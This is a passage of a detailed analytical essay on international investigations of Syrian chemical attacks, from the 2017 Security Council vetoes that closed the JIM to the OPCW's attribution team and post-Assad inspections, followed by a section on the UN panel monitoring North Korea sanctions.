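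It was reasonable to want more site visits, and Egypt and China wanted them too. But requiring a visit before the investigators could report would have held up the Khan Shaykhun case for a trip that could no longer settle much, because concrete already filled the crater.

Russia's representative called the US concessions cosmetic. They were cosmetic relative to his demands, since the sponsors neither required a visit nor reopened a finding, but they did matter to other members. Ethiopia's representative doubted that the JIM had been ready to reach its conclusions, but said that the United States had been flexible on that point and that he therefore had no reason to vote no. Kazakhstan, which had abstained in October, voted yes.

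The two sides also argued about who had refused to negotiate. The US representative said that Russia had held no consultations on its own draft. Russia's representative answered that his experts had met their US counterparts at least three times. Both statements may be true, because Security Council Report describes several rounds of talks on the US draft and none on the Russian one. It adds that some members doubted that Russia wanted to keep the JIM, because Russia rushed its texts to a vote knowing that most members would reject them. The US representative complained that Russia had planned its veto from the start. Russia's representative agreed, and said the reason was that the US text would have entrenched the JIM's errors.

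### Egypt's case for separating renewal from findings

Egypt voted for the October draft, abstained on both drafts of 16 November and voted for Japan's draft the next day. Its representative consistently argued that the Council should deal with the JIM's reports, which he saw as the substance of its work, separately from renewing its mandate and improving its methods. He could support the October draft because it only renewed the mandate. In his view, each of the rival drafts of 16 November tied renewal to a position on the report.

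That criticism applied to both sides. Russia wanted the Council to renew the JIM, but also to express regret at how it had reached its findings and to send it back to Khan Shaykhun. The United States had dropped its endorsement of the evidence, but its text still took note "in particular" of the latest report's findings and conclusions. A state could have voted for this mild language without agreeing that Syria was guilty, but the sponsors still lost Egypt's vote over it. Since they could not win Russia's vote, they gained nothing from the wording in the Council chamber.

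Separating the renewal from the report's findings is harder than Egypt's representative suggested. He also wanted better methods, including timely visits, sample collection and the study of every possible scenario, and it is hard to argue that a method is faulty without pointing to a finding it produced. A workable version might be to renew the mandate without other changes and debate the report at another meeting. But a permanent member that dislikes the findings has little reason to agree, because its vote counts most on the renewal.

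Egypt tried to draft a compromise in the days before the vote. According to Security Council Report, at least two members attempted one, but neither Russia nor the United States would support it. The ten elected members met regularly but could not agree on a common position. Some believed they were well placed to break the deadlock, while others feared that a third draft would undermine the talks on the US text.

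### The votes of 16 November

The meeting began with a dispute over which draft to vote on first. Under the Council's rule 32, members vote on drafts in the order they were submitted, so the Russian-Chinese text came first. Russia's representative asked for it to go second, arguing that a sponsor could decline the privilege of going first. The Council rejected his request by seven votes to three, with five abstentions, and he withdrew the draft.

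He did not explain what he hoped to gain. Once Russia had vetoed the US-led text, its own would have been the only draft left, with one day remaining before the JIM closed. Members who wanted the JIM to survive would probably have been under pressure to accept Russia's terms.

Russia still got the voting order it wanted. Bolivia's representative had put his support for the Russian text on record at the start of the meeting. After Russia vetoed the US-led draft, he used rule 35, which covers withdrawn drafts, to demand a vote on the Russian text. The US representative accused him of trying to trick the Council, and he replied that he would not apologise for using its rules. Only four members voted for the Russian draft.

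Russia's representative said after the vote that those who had voted against the text bore full responsibility for closing the JIM. The next day he said that three permanent members had effectively vetoed it. Syria's representative had already used the word "veto" before the Council voted.

The vote count does not support them, because Bolivia's draft won only four of the nine votes it needed. It would have had only seven even if France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all voted for it. Of the ten elected members, four voted against it and four abstained. The UN's press summary also mistakenly attributes the defeat to a permanent member's negative vote. The library entry for the draft, the United Nations' *Draft resolution* (2017), correctly attributes the defeat to a lack of votes.

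A stronger version of Russia's argument is that its own text was the only one available that day that could have kept the JIM open, since Russia was going to veto any renewal that did not meet its demands. The members who rejected it preferred no JIM to a JIM on those terms. Britain's representative came close to saying so when he described the Russian demands as entirely destructive. Rejecting the text meant giving up the evidence that even a restricted JIM could have gone on collecting. But a restricted JIM would also have had to reopen the cases its critics disliked and withhold conclusions wherever it lacked access. The other members were not obliged to accept those terms just because Russia had threatened to veto everything else.

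Kazakhstan was the only state that voted for both drafts on 16 November. Its representative thought the JIM should continue on almost any terms and sympathised with Russia's concerns about the report. China co-sponsored the Russian draft but abstained on the US one. Its representative saw positive provisions in the US draft, including those on site visits and terrorist groups, but said it did not fully meet some members' legitimate concerns about working methods. Neither China nor Kazakhstan ever voted against a renewal.

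### Japan's 30 days

Britain's representative said on 16 November that the JIM was finished. Ethiopia's representative disagreed and suggested a technical rollover, and the next day Japan put one to the vote. Japan had co-sponsored the US-led draft but abstained on the Russian one, so it had some claim to be a mediator.

The UN Security Council's record of 17 November, also titled *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), describes Japan's plan to extend the JIM for a month while the Secretary-General prepared proposals on its structure and methodology that reflected members' views. The US representative said that Japan had taken this provision from Russia's draft, in "virtually identical" language, and invited members to compare the two texts. She said Russia had wanted the Secretary-General to ask Council members for recommendations on strengthening the JIM. The day before, Russia's representative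 had described a similar clause with a 20-day deadline.

He now objected that the Secretary-General could not reflect the views of members who held opposite ones. Russia's draft would have had the same problem, if the US account of it is right. But the two drafts differed much more than that one provision suggests. Russia's would have settled the disputed points in advance by ordering the visits and the re-examination of Sarmin, leaving the Secretary-General to work out the rest, while Japan's would have left everything open. The US representative was therefore right about the wording, but Russia was not voting down its own proposal.

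Twelve members voted in favour, including Egypt, which rejoined the majority. China abstained, and its representative said that forcing a vote when members were so divided would not help. Bolivia's representative liked many of the draft's principles but voted no because its author had not involved everyone.

Russia's stated reason was that the Council had to fix the JIM's fundamental shortcomings before extending it for any period. This made tactical sense in the case of a one-year renewal, because Russia's bargaining power came from the expiry date. Once the Council had renewed the mandate for a year, any change to the JIM's methods would have needed nine votes and no veto from France, the United Kingdom or the United States, which were content with the JIM as it was.

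The argument does not work against a 30-day extension. Russia could still have vetoed the next renewal in December, and by then it would have had the Secretary-General's proposals. The JIM could hardly have completed a major investigation in those 30 days. Russia had also accepted a short extension before. On 31 October 2016, when the Council was divided over the JIM's first renewal, the United States proposed extending the mandate by two and a half weeks. The Council adopted the proposal unanimously and agreed on a full-year renewal before the extension expired.

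On 17 November, Russia's representative gave other reasons, which had less to do with methodology. He said the Council could not consider the JIM apart from the general context. He complained that the previous day's meeting had left an unpleasant aftertaste, and he objected to a US proposal at the OPCW that he thought would lead to an ultimatum to Syria. He said the JIM had rubber-stamped accusations against Syria, and that extending it would make the Council an accomplice in a fraud.

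### Was Russia protecting Syria?

The US and British representatives said Russia cast all three vetoes because it would not accept any investigation that blamed its ally. Britain's representative said Russian experts had made this abundantly clear in the negotiations, though this is one side's account of private talks. The US representative cited Russia's complaints as evidence, saying Russia had found no flaws in the JIM when it blamed Islamic State but many when it blamed the Syrian government.

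Russia's representative denied this and, as a counterexample, ridiculed the finding that Islamic State had used mustard gas at Umm Hawsh. He said the finding rested only on the group's earlier use of the gas. But he raised this at the end of the 16 November meeting, after the US representative had twice made the accusation. Both findings that his draft would have sent back for more work, on Khan Shaykhun and Sarmin, were against the Syrian government.

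The best evidence on Russia's side is its vote to renew the JIM in November 2016, after the JIM had already named the Syrian government as responsible for three chlorine attacks. A state determined to prevent any finding against Syria would have vetoed that renewal. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, which were not allies of Syria, had also expressed doubts about the evidence.

The accusation had since become more serious. Russia had helped negotiate Syria's chemical disarmament, and its representative was still telling the Council that the OPCW had overseen the removal and destruction of Syria's weapons. A finding that the government had used sarin in 2017 implied that the disarmament had been incomplete. It might also help justify force. The US representative warned on 16 November that her country would strike Syria again if it had to, and Syria's representative said that Russia had worked to prevent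 another tragedy like those in Libya and Iraq. But closing the JIM was a weak way to prevent strikes, because the United States had attacked Shayrat in April without waiting for the JIM to investigate.

Russia may have sincerely believed that the Khan Shaykhun report was bad, and some of its criticisms were sound. But a wish to stop further findings against Syria explains all three vetoes better than concern about methods does. Russia's veto of Japan's draft is the hardest fact to reconcile with a wish to improve the JIM, because it ended both the JIM and the talks on improving it.

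After the vote on 17 November, Ukraine's representative warned that once the mandate ended that night, there would be nothing left to extend and the Council would have to start again from the beginning. Russia's representative, who spoke later, saw no need for drama, because members could go on discussing the JIM and perhaps revive it. Sweden had asked for immediate private consultations, and the meeting closed at 7.05 p.m., with less than five hours left. The members did not agree that evening, and the mandate lapsed. Rival drafts for a replacement failed in April 2018. When the JIM closed, the OPCW was still examining some 60 allegations of chemical attacks in Syria. Its Fact-Finding Mission could confirm that an attack had taken place but could not identify who was responsible.

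## Naming those responsible after the JIM, 2018 to 2026

On 7 April 2018, less than five months after the JIM closed, dozens of people died in what looked like a chemical attack in Douma, a suburb of Damascus. Within days the Security Council voted on three draft resolutions and adopted none. According to UN News' *Security Council fails to adopt three resolutions on chemical weapons use*, the United States proposed a new one-year mechanism to identify perpetrators. Twelve members voted in favour, Bolivia and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was its twelfth veto on Syria. Russia's own draft would also have set up a one-year mechanism, but the Council itself would have decided who was to blame. It won six votes, three short of the nine needed. A second Russian draft, on the work of the Fact-Finding Mission, won five.

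Russia could stop the JIM only when its mandate came up for renewal. Under Russia's plan for a new mechanism, the Council itself would have assigned blame. Each finding would presumably have been a substantive decision, so a permanent member could have vetoed the ones it disliked while the investigators carried on working. Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan nevertheless voted for both proposed mechanisms, as Kazakhstan had done with the rival drafts of November 2017.

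### The vote in The Hague

Supporters of attribution had already started looking for another forum. In January 2018 France launched a partnership against impunity for chemical attacks, which more than 40 states joined. In the spring the group turned to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where all the treaty's members sit, each with one vote and none with a veto. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that on 29 May the United Kingdom and 11 other countries asked for a special session. They needed the backing of a third of the membership and had it by early June.

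The Conference tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. On 27 June the British proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, and needed 71. With 82 members in favour, opponents would have needed 42 votes to block it.

Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018) reported that Britain's ambassador called this an overwhelming majority. That is true of the votes cast, but 152 states attended the session, according to a British ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), so about 46 voted neither way. The proposal would have failed if 18 of those had voted no, or if the rule had required two thirds of all states attending. Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela each tried to amend the text. The Stockholm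 research institute SIPRI records that none of their amendments won more than 23 votes.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) expressed regret that the Security Council had not renewed the JIM. In paragraph 10, the members instructed the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The instruction has no expiry date. Opponents would need a two-thirds vote of their own to withdraw it, and in June 2018 they were 47 votes short. The work still depends on the OPCW's budget, which the members also vote on, but no single state can block that either.

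### Did the members have the power?

Russia, Iran, Syria and their allies opposed the decision. Russia argued that the convention gives the OPCW no authority to assign blame, that only the Security Council could do so, and that the proposal therefore amended the treaty without following the amendment procedure. Under Article XV of the convention, a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment, so if the proposal was an amendment, Russia could have blocked it alone, as it could in the Security Council.

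The supporters relied on existing treaty provisions, which they listed in the decision's preamble. Article VIII allows the Conference to take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope and requires it to review compliance. The preamble also cites a paragraph of the Verification Annex, which contains the inspection rules. That paragraph requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything they learn that might help identify the origin of the weapons. Paragraph 10 of the decision stays close to this wording. It requires the staff to identify perpetrators by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

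The supporters had the better argument, though by a smaller margin than the vote suggests. Reporting where a weapon came from is a smaller task than naming the unit that dropped it, and the annex provides for inspections of particular incidents but does not mention a standing team of investigators. But members must review compliance with a ban on chemical weapons, and they can hardly do that without asking who broke it.

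They also kept the new power narrow, as Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, explained in his *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Paragraph 10 covers only Syria. Elsewhere, the members endorsed attribution as a principle and allowed the staff to help with a state's own investigation if the state asks. Arias said that in June 2018, authority to name perpetrators in any member state was "out of the question", and that the members would have to grant it case by case.

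### How the new team differed from the JIM

Arias created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019. Like the JIM, it is not a court and has to wait for the Fact-Finding Mission to confirm an attack.

| | JIM | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Unanimous Security Council resolution | Decision of the treaty's members, 82 to 24 |
| Duration | One year at a time | No end date |
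| Cases | Attacks the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed | Confirmed attacks on which the JIM had reached no conclusion |
| Standard of proof | Three levels, the lowest being "sufficient evidence" | One level, "reasonable grounds" |
| Access | All parties in Syria had a legal duty to grant it | Relied on voluntary cooperation; Syria refused entry until the government fell |
| Reports go to | Security Council | OPCW Executive Council and UN Secretary-General |

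The IIT's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is close to the lowest level on the JIM's scale, despite the different name. The team's fifth report explains it as a sufficient and reliable body of information (OPCW, 2026). The JIM could use its scale to show that it was surer of one case than another, but the IIT cannot do this with a single standard.

Access was a much bigger difference. The Assad government had cooperated with the JIM in part, but it gave the IIT nothing of use and kept it out of the country. The team completed its first four reports without entering Syria, so Russia's 2017 complaint about missing site visits applied even more strongly to the IIT. The investigators could use samples and munitions that the Fact-Finding Mission had collected, and they interviewed witnesses outside Syria.

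### Seven attacks in five reports

The IIT has attributed seven attacks, six of them to the Syrian government's forces.

| Report | Place | Date of attack | Chemical | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah | 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah | 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
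| April 2021 | Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The IIT's first report appeared on 8 April 2020, nearly 29 months after the JIM's mandate lapsed. Finding a new forum and winning the vote took seven months, setting up the team took almost a year, and the investigation took another ten months. The IIT needed more than 21 months from the June 2018 decision to name its first perpetrators, while the JIM had named its first about a year after the Security Council created it. The IIT has also worked more slowly since, with seven attributions in about six and a half years, compared with the JIM's six in two years.

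The Ltamenah case had reached the JIM two weeks before it closed. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, quotes the findings. On 25 March 2017 a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital, affecting at least 30 people. Five days later a Sukhoi Su-22 from Shayrat dropped a bomb containing sarin, affecting at least 60.

The Ltamenah finding also makes the JIM's conclusion about the 4 April attack on Khan Shaykhun more plausible, because the air force had apparently carried out the same kind of attack five days earlier. It does not prove that the aircraft at Khan Shaykhun was also an Su-22 from Shayrat, two details the JIM had been unable to establish. The JIM took less than four months over Khan Shaykhun. At that pace, it could have reported on Ltamenah by the spring of 2018.

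The attacks on Saraqib and Douma both happened while nobody at the OPCW or the JIM could attribute them. The same government had already used sarin and chlorine while the JIM was at work, so the threat of exposure had not deterred it much before, and the JIM's closure may not explain the later attacks.

### The Kafr Zita investigation

The fifth report shows what the team could do with an old case and a government that started cooperating late. On the evening of 1 October 2016, a cylinder landed by a cave system in Kafr Zita, near a hospital. It injured 35 people the team could name and affected dozens more. The Fact-Finding Mission had obtained the cylinder in April 2017, and the OPCW had stored it since.

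The investigators tested four scenarios: someone released a chemical at the site and planted an old cylinder there, someone staged the whole event with an empty cylinder and actors, the weapon arrived by air, or it arrived by some other means, such as a rocket.

The investigators first examined whether the cylinder had released chlorine. Rust on its neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust on its body, as expected if liquefied gas had streamed from the top. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with this kind of paint was 21 times more concentrated at the neck. The brass of the broken valve had lost its zinc and turned red-brown, a colour that further corrosion soon hides. Photographs from the next day show that colour, so the cylinder could not have been left over from a much earlier attack.

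To establish how the cylinder got there, a ballistics expert calculated from the damage that it had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second, almost vertically. Nothing nearby was tall enough for a cylinder dropped by hand to reach that speed. More than 40,000 simulated drops left three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or a low-flying aeroplane. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and none described the flight path that an aeroplane would have needed.

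To trace the helicopter, the team listed 13 airbases within range. Opposition forces held six and flew no manned aircraft. Aleppo's airport was unsuitable, and satellite images showed the right type of helicopter at only four of the remaining six. Witnesses, former pilots and military experts pointed to Hama, where the air force had assigned several helicopters to an elite unit, the Tiger Forces.

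The JIM had also argued by elimination at Sarmin, but the IIT took the technical work further and named a unit, though it could not establish who had given the order. Its argument from the weapon's design is clever but less secure. The attack was the first known to use a chlorine cylinder in a finned metal cradle, a design that government forces used repeatedly afterwards. The team reasoned that anyone framing the government would have copied an older design.

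Syria's new authorities helped the team and supplied documents in September 2025. They have an obvious interest in a finding against their predecessors, but this is less of a concern because the cylinder, the laboratory results and the simulations do not depend on the authorities. Security and logistics kept the team from visiting Kafr Zita, though its experts expected little from a visit after nine years.

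### The leaked documents about Douma

The longest argument was over Douma. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine. Two months later an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, leaked. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed the two cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Later that year WikiLeaks published internal messages in which another inspector objected to managers' edits to an early draft of the Mission's report. Russia cited both men's complaints as evidence that the OPCW had suppressed findings that helped Syria.

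The OPCW answered that Henderson's paper concerned who was responsible, which the Mission had no authority to decide, and that the new team would consider it. In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, Arias said that the two inspectors had incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

The first answer is partly reasonable, since whoever placed or dropped the cylinders was the attacker. But how the cylinders arrived is also evidence of whether an attack took place, so the Mission could not entirely avoid the question. The second answer addressed the inspectors' standing more than their calculations. The leaks show that specialists inside the OPCW disagreed, and it would have done better to publish the competing analyses side by side.

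The IIT then investigated the case from January 2021 to December 2022. It concluded that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped the cylinders on two apartment buildings, killing 43 people it could name, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The IIT's investigation is the best reply to Henderson because it addresses the same physical question with more evidence. The Kafr Zita findings add some support, since they describe a similar munition from 18 months earlier. Neither report persuaded Russia, and both Russia and Syria continued to describe the OPCW as a tool of the West.

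### Penalties under the treaty

On 9 July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council responded to the first report by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used in the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the gaps in its original 2013 declaration. Syria did none of this.

In April 2021 the Conference voted by the necessary two-thirds majority to suspend some of Syria's rights. SpaceWar carried a report that no country had been punished this way before in the OPCW's history. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria lost its vote, its right to stand for the Executive Council, and its right to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

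L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, which seems right, since one vote among 193 seldom decides anything. In late 2023 the members went further and voted for collective measures to stop transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. Under the convention they can only recommend such measures, whereas the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state. In the Security Council that December, the UAE Mission to the UN criticized the decision as unprecedented and urged the OPCW to keep to its technical role and to consensus.

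### Inside Syria after Assad

Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later Arias visited Damascus with a delegation that included the first IIT member to enter Syria. The new president promised full access. OPCW teams have been visiting suspected sites since March 2025. In June 2025 the OPCW brought its Syrian work, including attribution, under a new Office of Special Missions.

Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons locations. By May 2026 the inspectors had information on more than 100 others and had visited over 20 locations, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The authorities had handed over 37 boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Fighting in the region forced the staff to leave in March, but they returned and in May found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

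These undeclared munitions settle part of the argument about Syria's disarmament by confirming that Syria hid some of its weapons, as the treaty's members had inferred in 2018 from the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. A hidden bomb does not show who attacked a particular town, but the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) argues that some of the munitions match weapons used in documented attacks.

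The work remains complicated despite Syria's cooperation. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Nineteen of the 26 problems that the OPCW had raised with Syria's declaration were still open in late June 2026.

The members nevertheless restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, by consensus and with 67 sponsors. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything demanded of it first, but in November 2025 the Conference authorized the Executive Council to act sooner, taking account of progress. The suspension had no end date, but no state could keep it in place alone. In the Security Council, a permanent member could have done so by vetoing any resolution to end it, known as a reverse veto.

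Destruction began that summer. Sabrina Dallafior, the current Director-General, told the Conference on 24 November that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such operation in Syria since 2014. Ibrahim (2026) adds in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a dispatch for Syria's state news agency, that a team found suspected production or weapons equipment in early November. Shatta (2026) reported for the same agency, in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, that a Syrian minister announced on 23 November the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification.

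### The missing link to the Security Council

The OPCW's findings can still reach the Security Council. The IIT reports to the Secretary-General as well as the Executive Council, and under the convention, the OPCW's governing bodies must bring especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council also receives the Director-General's monthly reports on Syria. But it imposed no measures on Syria in response to any of the IIT's reports, and Russia could have vetoed any attempt to do so.

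The move to The Hague made little difference to sanctions, because vetoes had also kept the JIM's findings from leading to any. Losing Russia's consent was more serious. Russia had helped design the JIM and had voted for it twice, so it had to explain why it rejected the results. But it had opposed the IIT from the start, so it could dismiss each report as the work of an illegitimate body. The Security Council had also required every armed group in Syria to give the JIM access, which a treaty among states cannot do.

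The move did save the evidence. The IIT passes its material to a UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria. The General Assembly, where Russia has no veto, created that body in 2016. Prosecutors may eventually use the material against individuals. Abdulghany warns that inspectors must therefore document and sample the remaining weapons before anyone destroys them.

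## The North Korea sanctions panel, 2009 to early 2024

Russia kept voting to renew the North Korea panel until 2024, long after it had closed the JIM. The JIM investigated individual attacks after they had happened, while the panel had to track an ongoing trade run by people trying to hide it.

### The sanctions and the 1718 Committee

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and last expanded them in 2017, after its most recent test. *Russia's Veto* (2024), by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts ten Council resolutions on North Korea that Russia supported. The sanctions are all still in force. North Korea may not buy or sell weapons, export coal or seafood, or import luxury goods. It may import only a limited amount of refined petroleum each year. States must send North Korean workers home and freeze the assets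 of the people, companies and ships on a UN list.

The 1718 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution, oversees the sanctions. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) sets out its tasks, which include acting on alleged violations, asking states how they enforce the sanctions, granting exemptions and adding names to the sanctions list. The committee acts only if all 15 members agree.

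A committee of this kind cannot easily investigate. Its members are diplomats with other work to do, and some represent countries whose ports and companies are under suspicion. When one government accuses another's shipowners, the rest need someone to check the accusation. Most states also have no intelligence service that watches North Korea. Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the panel from 2021 to 2023, argues in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that the panel's reports were the only way most states could understand their detailed obligations.

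### How the panel worked

The panel began with seven experts and gained an eighth in 2013, according to the Committee's annual report to the UN Security Council (2018). The Secretary-General appointed them after consulting the Committee (United Nations, *Letter dated 24 April 2017 from the Secretary-General*, 2017). The experts were formally independent. The Security Council stressed the importance of "credible, fact-based, independent assessments" when it renewed the panel's mandate in 2017, and the experts' UN contracts required impartiality.

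The choice of nationalities worked against this. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) note in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, an International Crisis Group analysis, that the panel always included one expert from each permanent member of the Security Council, one from Japan and one from South Korea, which left one seat for the rest of the world. The seven countries with a guaranteed seat included China, North Korea's main trading partner, and the governments pressing hardest for tougher sanctions.

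Many investigations started with a tip from a government, often intelligence with details removed to protect its source. The experts then looked for confirmation in satellite images, ship-tracking data, company registers, trade statistics and photographs. They wrote to the governments and companies concerned, and gave anyone they planned to name a chance to respond before publication.

States often did not answer the panel's letters. For its March 2023 report, the UN Panel of Experts (2023) asked 16 states about trade with North Korea that appeared to fall under the sanctions, and 11 had not replied by the time it was published. The letters were still worth sending because the raw data could be badly wrong. A UN trade database showed Cyprus, El Salvador and Trinidad and Tobago trading with North Korea in goods that might count as arms. All three replied that the records were mistaken and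 the trade had been with South Korea. Such errors usually arise when a customs officer types North Korea's country code, KP, instead of South Korea's, KR.

The panel normally issued two reports a year, a midterm one around September and a final one around March. It discussed each with the 1718 Committee before sending it to the Council for publication, but did not need the Committee's approval. In the renewal talks of early 2024, China proposed that the Committee endorse each report first, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Any of the Committee's 15 members could then have held a report back indefinitely.

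### The case of the *Shundlli*

North Korea can get around the limit on petroleum by having it transferred at sea. A tanker loads legally at a foreign port, meets a second ship offshore and pumps the oil across, so the first tanker never enters North Korean waters. Ships normally broadcast their identity and position through a radio system called AIS, but a crew that wants to hide a meeting can switch it off.

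In March 2023, a ship called the *Shundlli* took on oil destined for North Korea from another vessel, the *Midas*, according to the midterm report that the UN Panel of Experts (2023) issued that September. The panel used commercial tracking data to reconstruct the *Shundlli*'s later voyages and found a monthly pattern that pointed to further transfers until at least June.

A government that the panel did not name gave it a list of the *Shundlli*'s deliveries to North Korean tankers between December 2022 and June 2023. None of the receiving tankers had been broadcasting its position, and the *Shundlli* had reportedly blocked its signal around the time of each transfer.

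The panel also found that the ship's registered owner and manager since January 2022 had been HongKong Great Star Development. The company had also been the last registered owner of two other vessels, the *Sea Star 5* and the *Yuko Maru 8*, before they appeared under the North Korean flag with new names in July and October 2022.

The experts wrote to the company and to the registries where the two vessels had been listed. Panama replied that it had removed the *Sea Star 5* from its register on 7 June 2022, supposedly so that the ship could move to Palau's, but a month later the ship was North Korean. Palau had not yet answered about the *Yuko Maru 8*, and the report records no reply from the company.

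The list of deliveries came from one government, and tracking data cannot show what a ship did while its signal was off, so the evidence is not conclusive. But the voyages fit the list, and it would be quite a coincidence if an innocent owner had also had two ships end up in the North Korean fleet within a year. The panel was reasonably careful to separate what it had established from what it suspected. It stated the March transfer as fact and described the company as still under investigation.

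In other cases the panel printed a government's denial beside its own evidence and left readers to compare them. For example, it tracked a North Korean ship, the *Hung Bong 3*, as it travelled without a signal to unload at the Chinese port of Lianyungang, where North Korean ships had previously delivered banned coal. China answered that the ship had declared one visit in January 2023 and had arrived and left empty, which would be unusual for a cargo ship.

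### What came of the findings

Penton-Voak writes that after 2017 the 1718 Committee took no concrete action on any of the panel's recommendations about enforcing the sanctions, although it handled humanitarian exemptions efficiently. Russia and China blocked a request from 55 states for action on the excess oil deliveries, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), a review of the panel's last report.

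National governments and private companies made more use of the reports. Green and colleagues found that many states improved their customs and export controls. Penton-Voak recalls that banks and insurers were eager to act on every detail, such as a ship's name or an account number. Hugh Griffiths, another former head of the panel, told Reuters that they relied on the reports to freeze and close accounts (Taipei Times, 2024). Both men have reason to think well of the panel's work, and nobody has measured the effect, which Penton-Voak himself says was largely unseen. Their claim is still plausible, because a bank that cannot easily act on a rumour from a foreign intelligence service can cite a UN report.

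The panel also proposed sanctions relief. George Lopez, an American who served on it twice, says in USIP's *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* that the panel's investigations and meetings led to new humanitarian exemptions.

None of this stopped North Korea. The panel's final report, published on 7 March 2024, ran to 615 pages, and 38 North's review draws these figures from it:

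- North Korean tankers made 87 oil deliveries to the country's ports in the first nine months of 2023. By the end of September imports had probably reached two or three times the annual limit, which North Korea had likely exceeded for the sixth year running.
- Over about six years, 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies brought in about $3 billion.
- The panel was investigating 17 cryptocurrency thefts in 2023 that may have been worth $750 million.

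Some governments told the panel that cybercrime supplied about half of North Korea's foreign income and 40 per cent of the money for its weapons programmes. These are the governments' estimates, not the panel's findings, and the underlying totals are uncertain.

Russia argued that the sanctions had failed, and numbers like these partly support that argument. But the same report also found that North Korea, while making more of its own missile parts, probably still needed foreign suppliers for some of the materials in solid rocket fuel, as *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) notes. Controls on those materials could therefore still matter. South Korean officials think the sanctions slowed the weapons programmes without stopping them.

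### The end of unanimity

The Council had adopted its sanctions on North Korea unanimously. In Penton-Voak's judgment, Russia and China had lost interest in enforcing them by 2019. In October 2021 China circulated a draft resolution that would have eased some of them on humanitarian grounds. On 26 May 2022 Russia and China vetoed a US draft that would have tightened the sanctions after a series of North Korean missile tests. The other 13 members voted in favour.

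Neither government was trying to close the panel yet. Both voted to renew it in March 2022, two months before the veto, and again in March 2023, although Davenport reports that Russia used the 2023 renewal to try to narrow the panel's work. A state can oppose new sanctions and still accept an investigator for existing ones, particularly if it has a say in what the investigator publishes.

Russia and China had such a say through their experts, because the panel made its decisions by consensus, like the Committee above it. Penton-Voak describes this as a veto for the Russian and Chinese experts, who could keep individual investigations out of a report or weaken its analysis. He told journalists in Seoul in August 2023 that "two colleagues" consistently misused the rule, often without giving reasons. He said the coming report would be "fundamentally diluted", according to Daum News' *China,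 Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*.

An expert who disagreed with a passage could dissent in a footnote instead of blocking it. In 2021 the Chinese expert added a series of dissenting footnotes to a report, a step Green and colleagues call highly unusual. Footnotes were better than blocking because readers could see both the evidence and the objection. When an expert blocked a passage, readers could not tell that evidence had been left out.

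That makes the damage hard to judge from outside. A former senior member told Reuters that the last report barely mentioned China, and that this could not be an accurate picture of how North Korea evaded sanctions. But the censorship was incomplete. The September 2023 report, which Penton-Voak had called diluted, still described coal transfers in Chinese waters and named the port.

Penton-Voak writes that the consensus rule also led governments to share less intelligence with the panel, because they saw that objections from the Russian and Chinese experts kept it from using the best of what they sent. The panel's reports then had less evidence behind them, which made it easier to call them thin.

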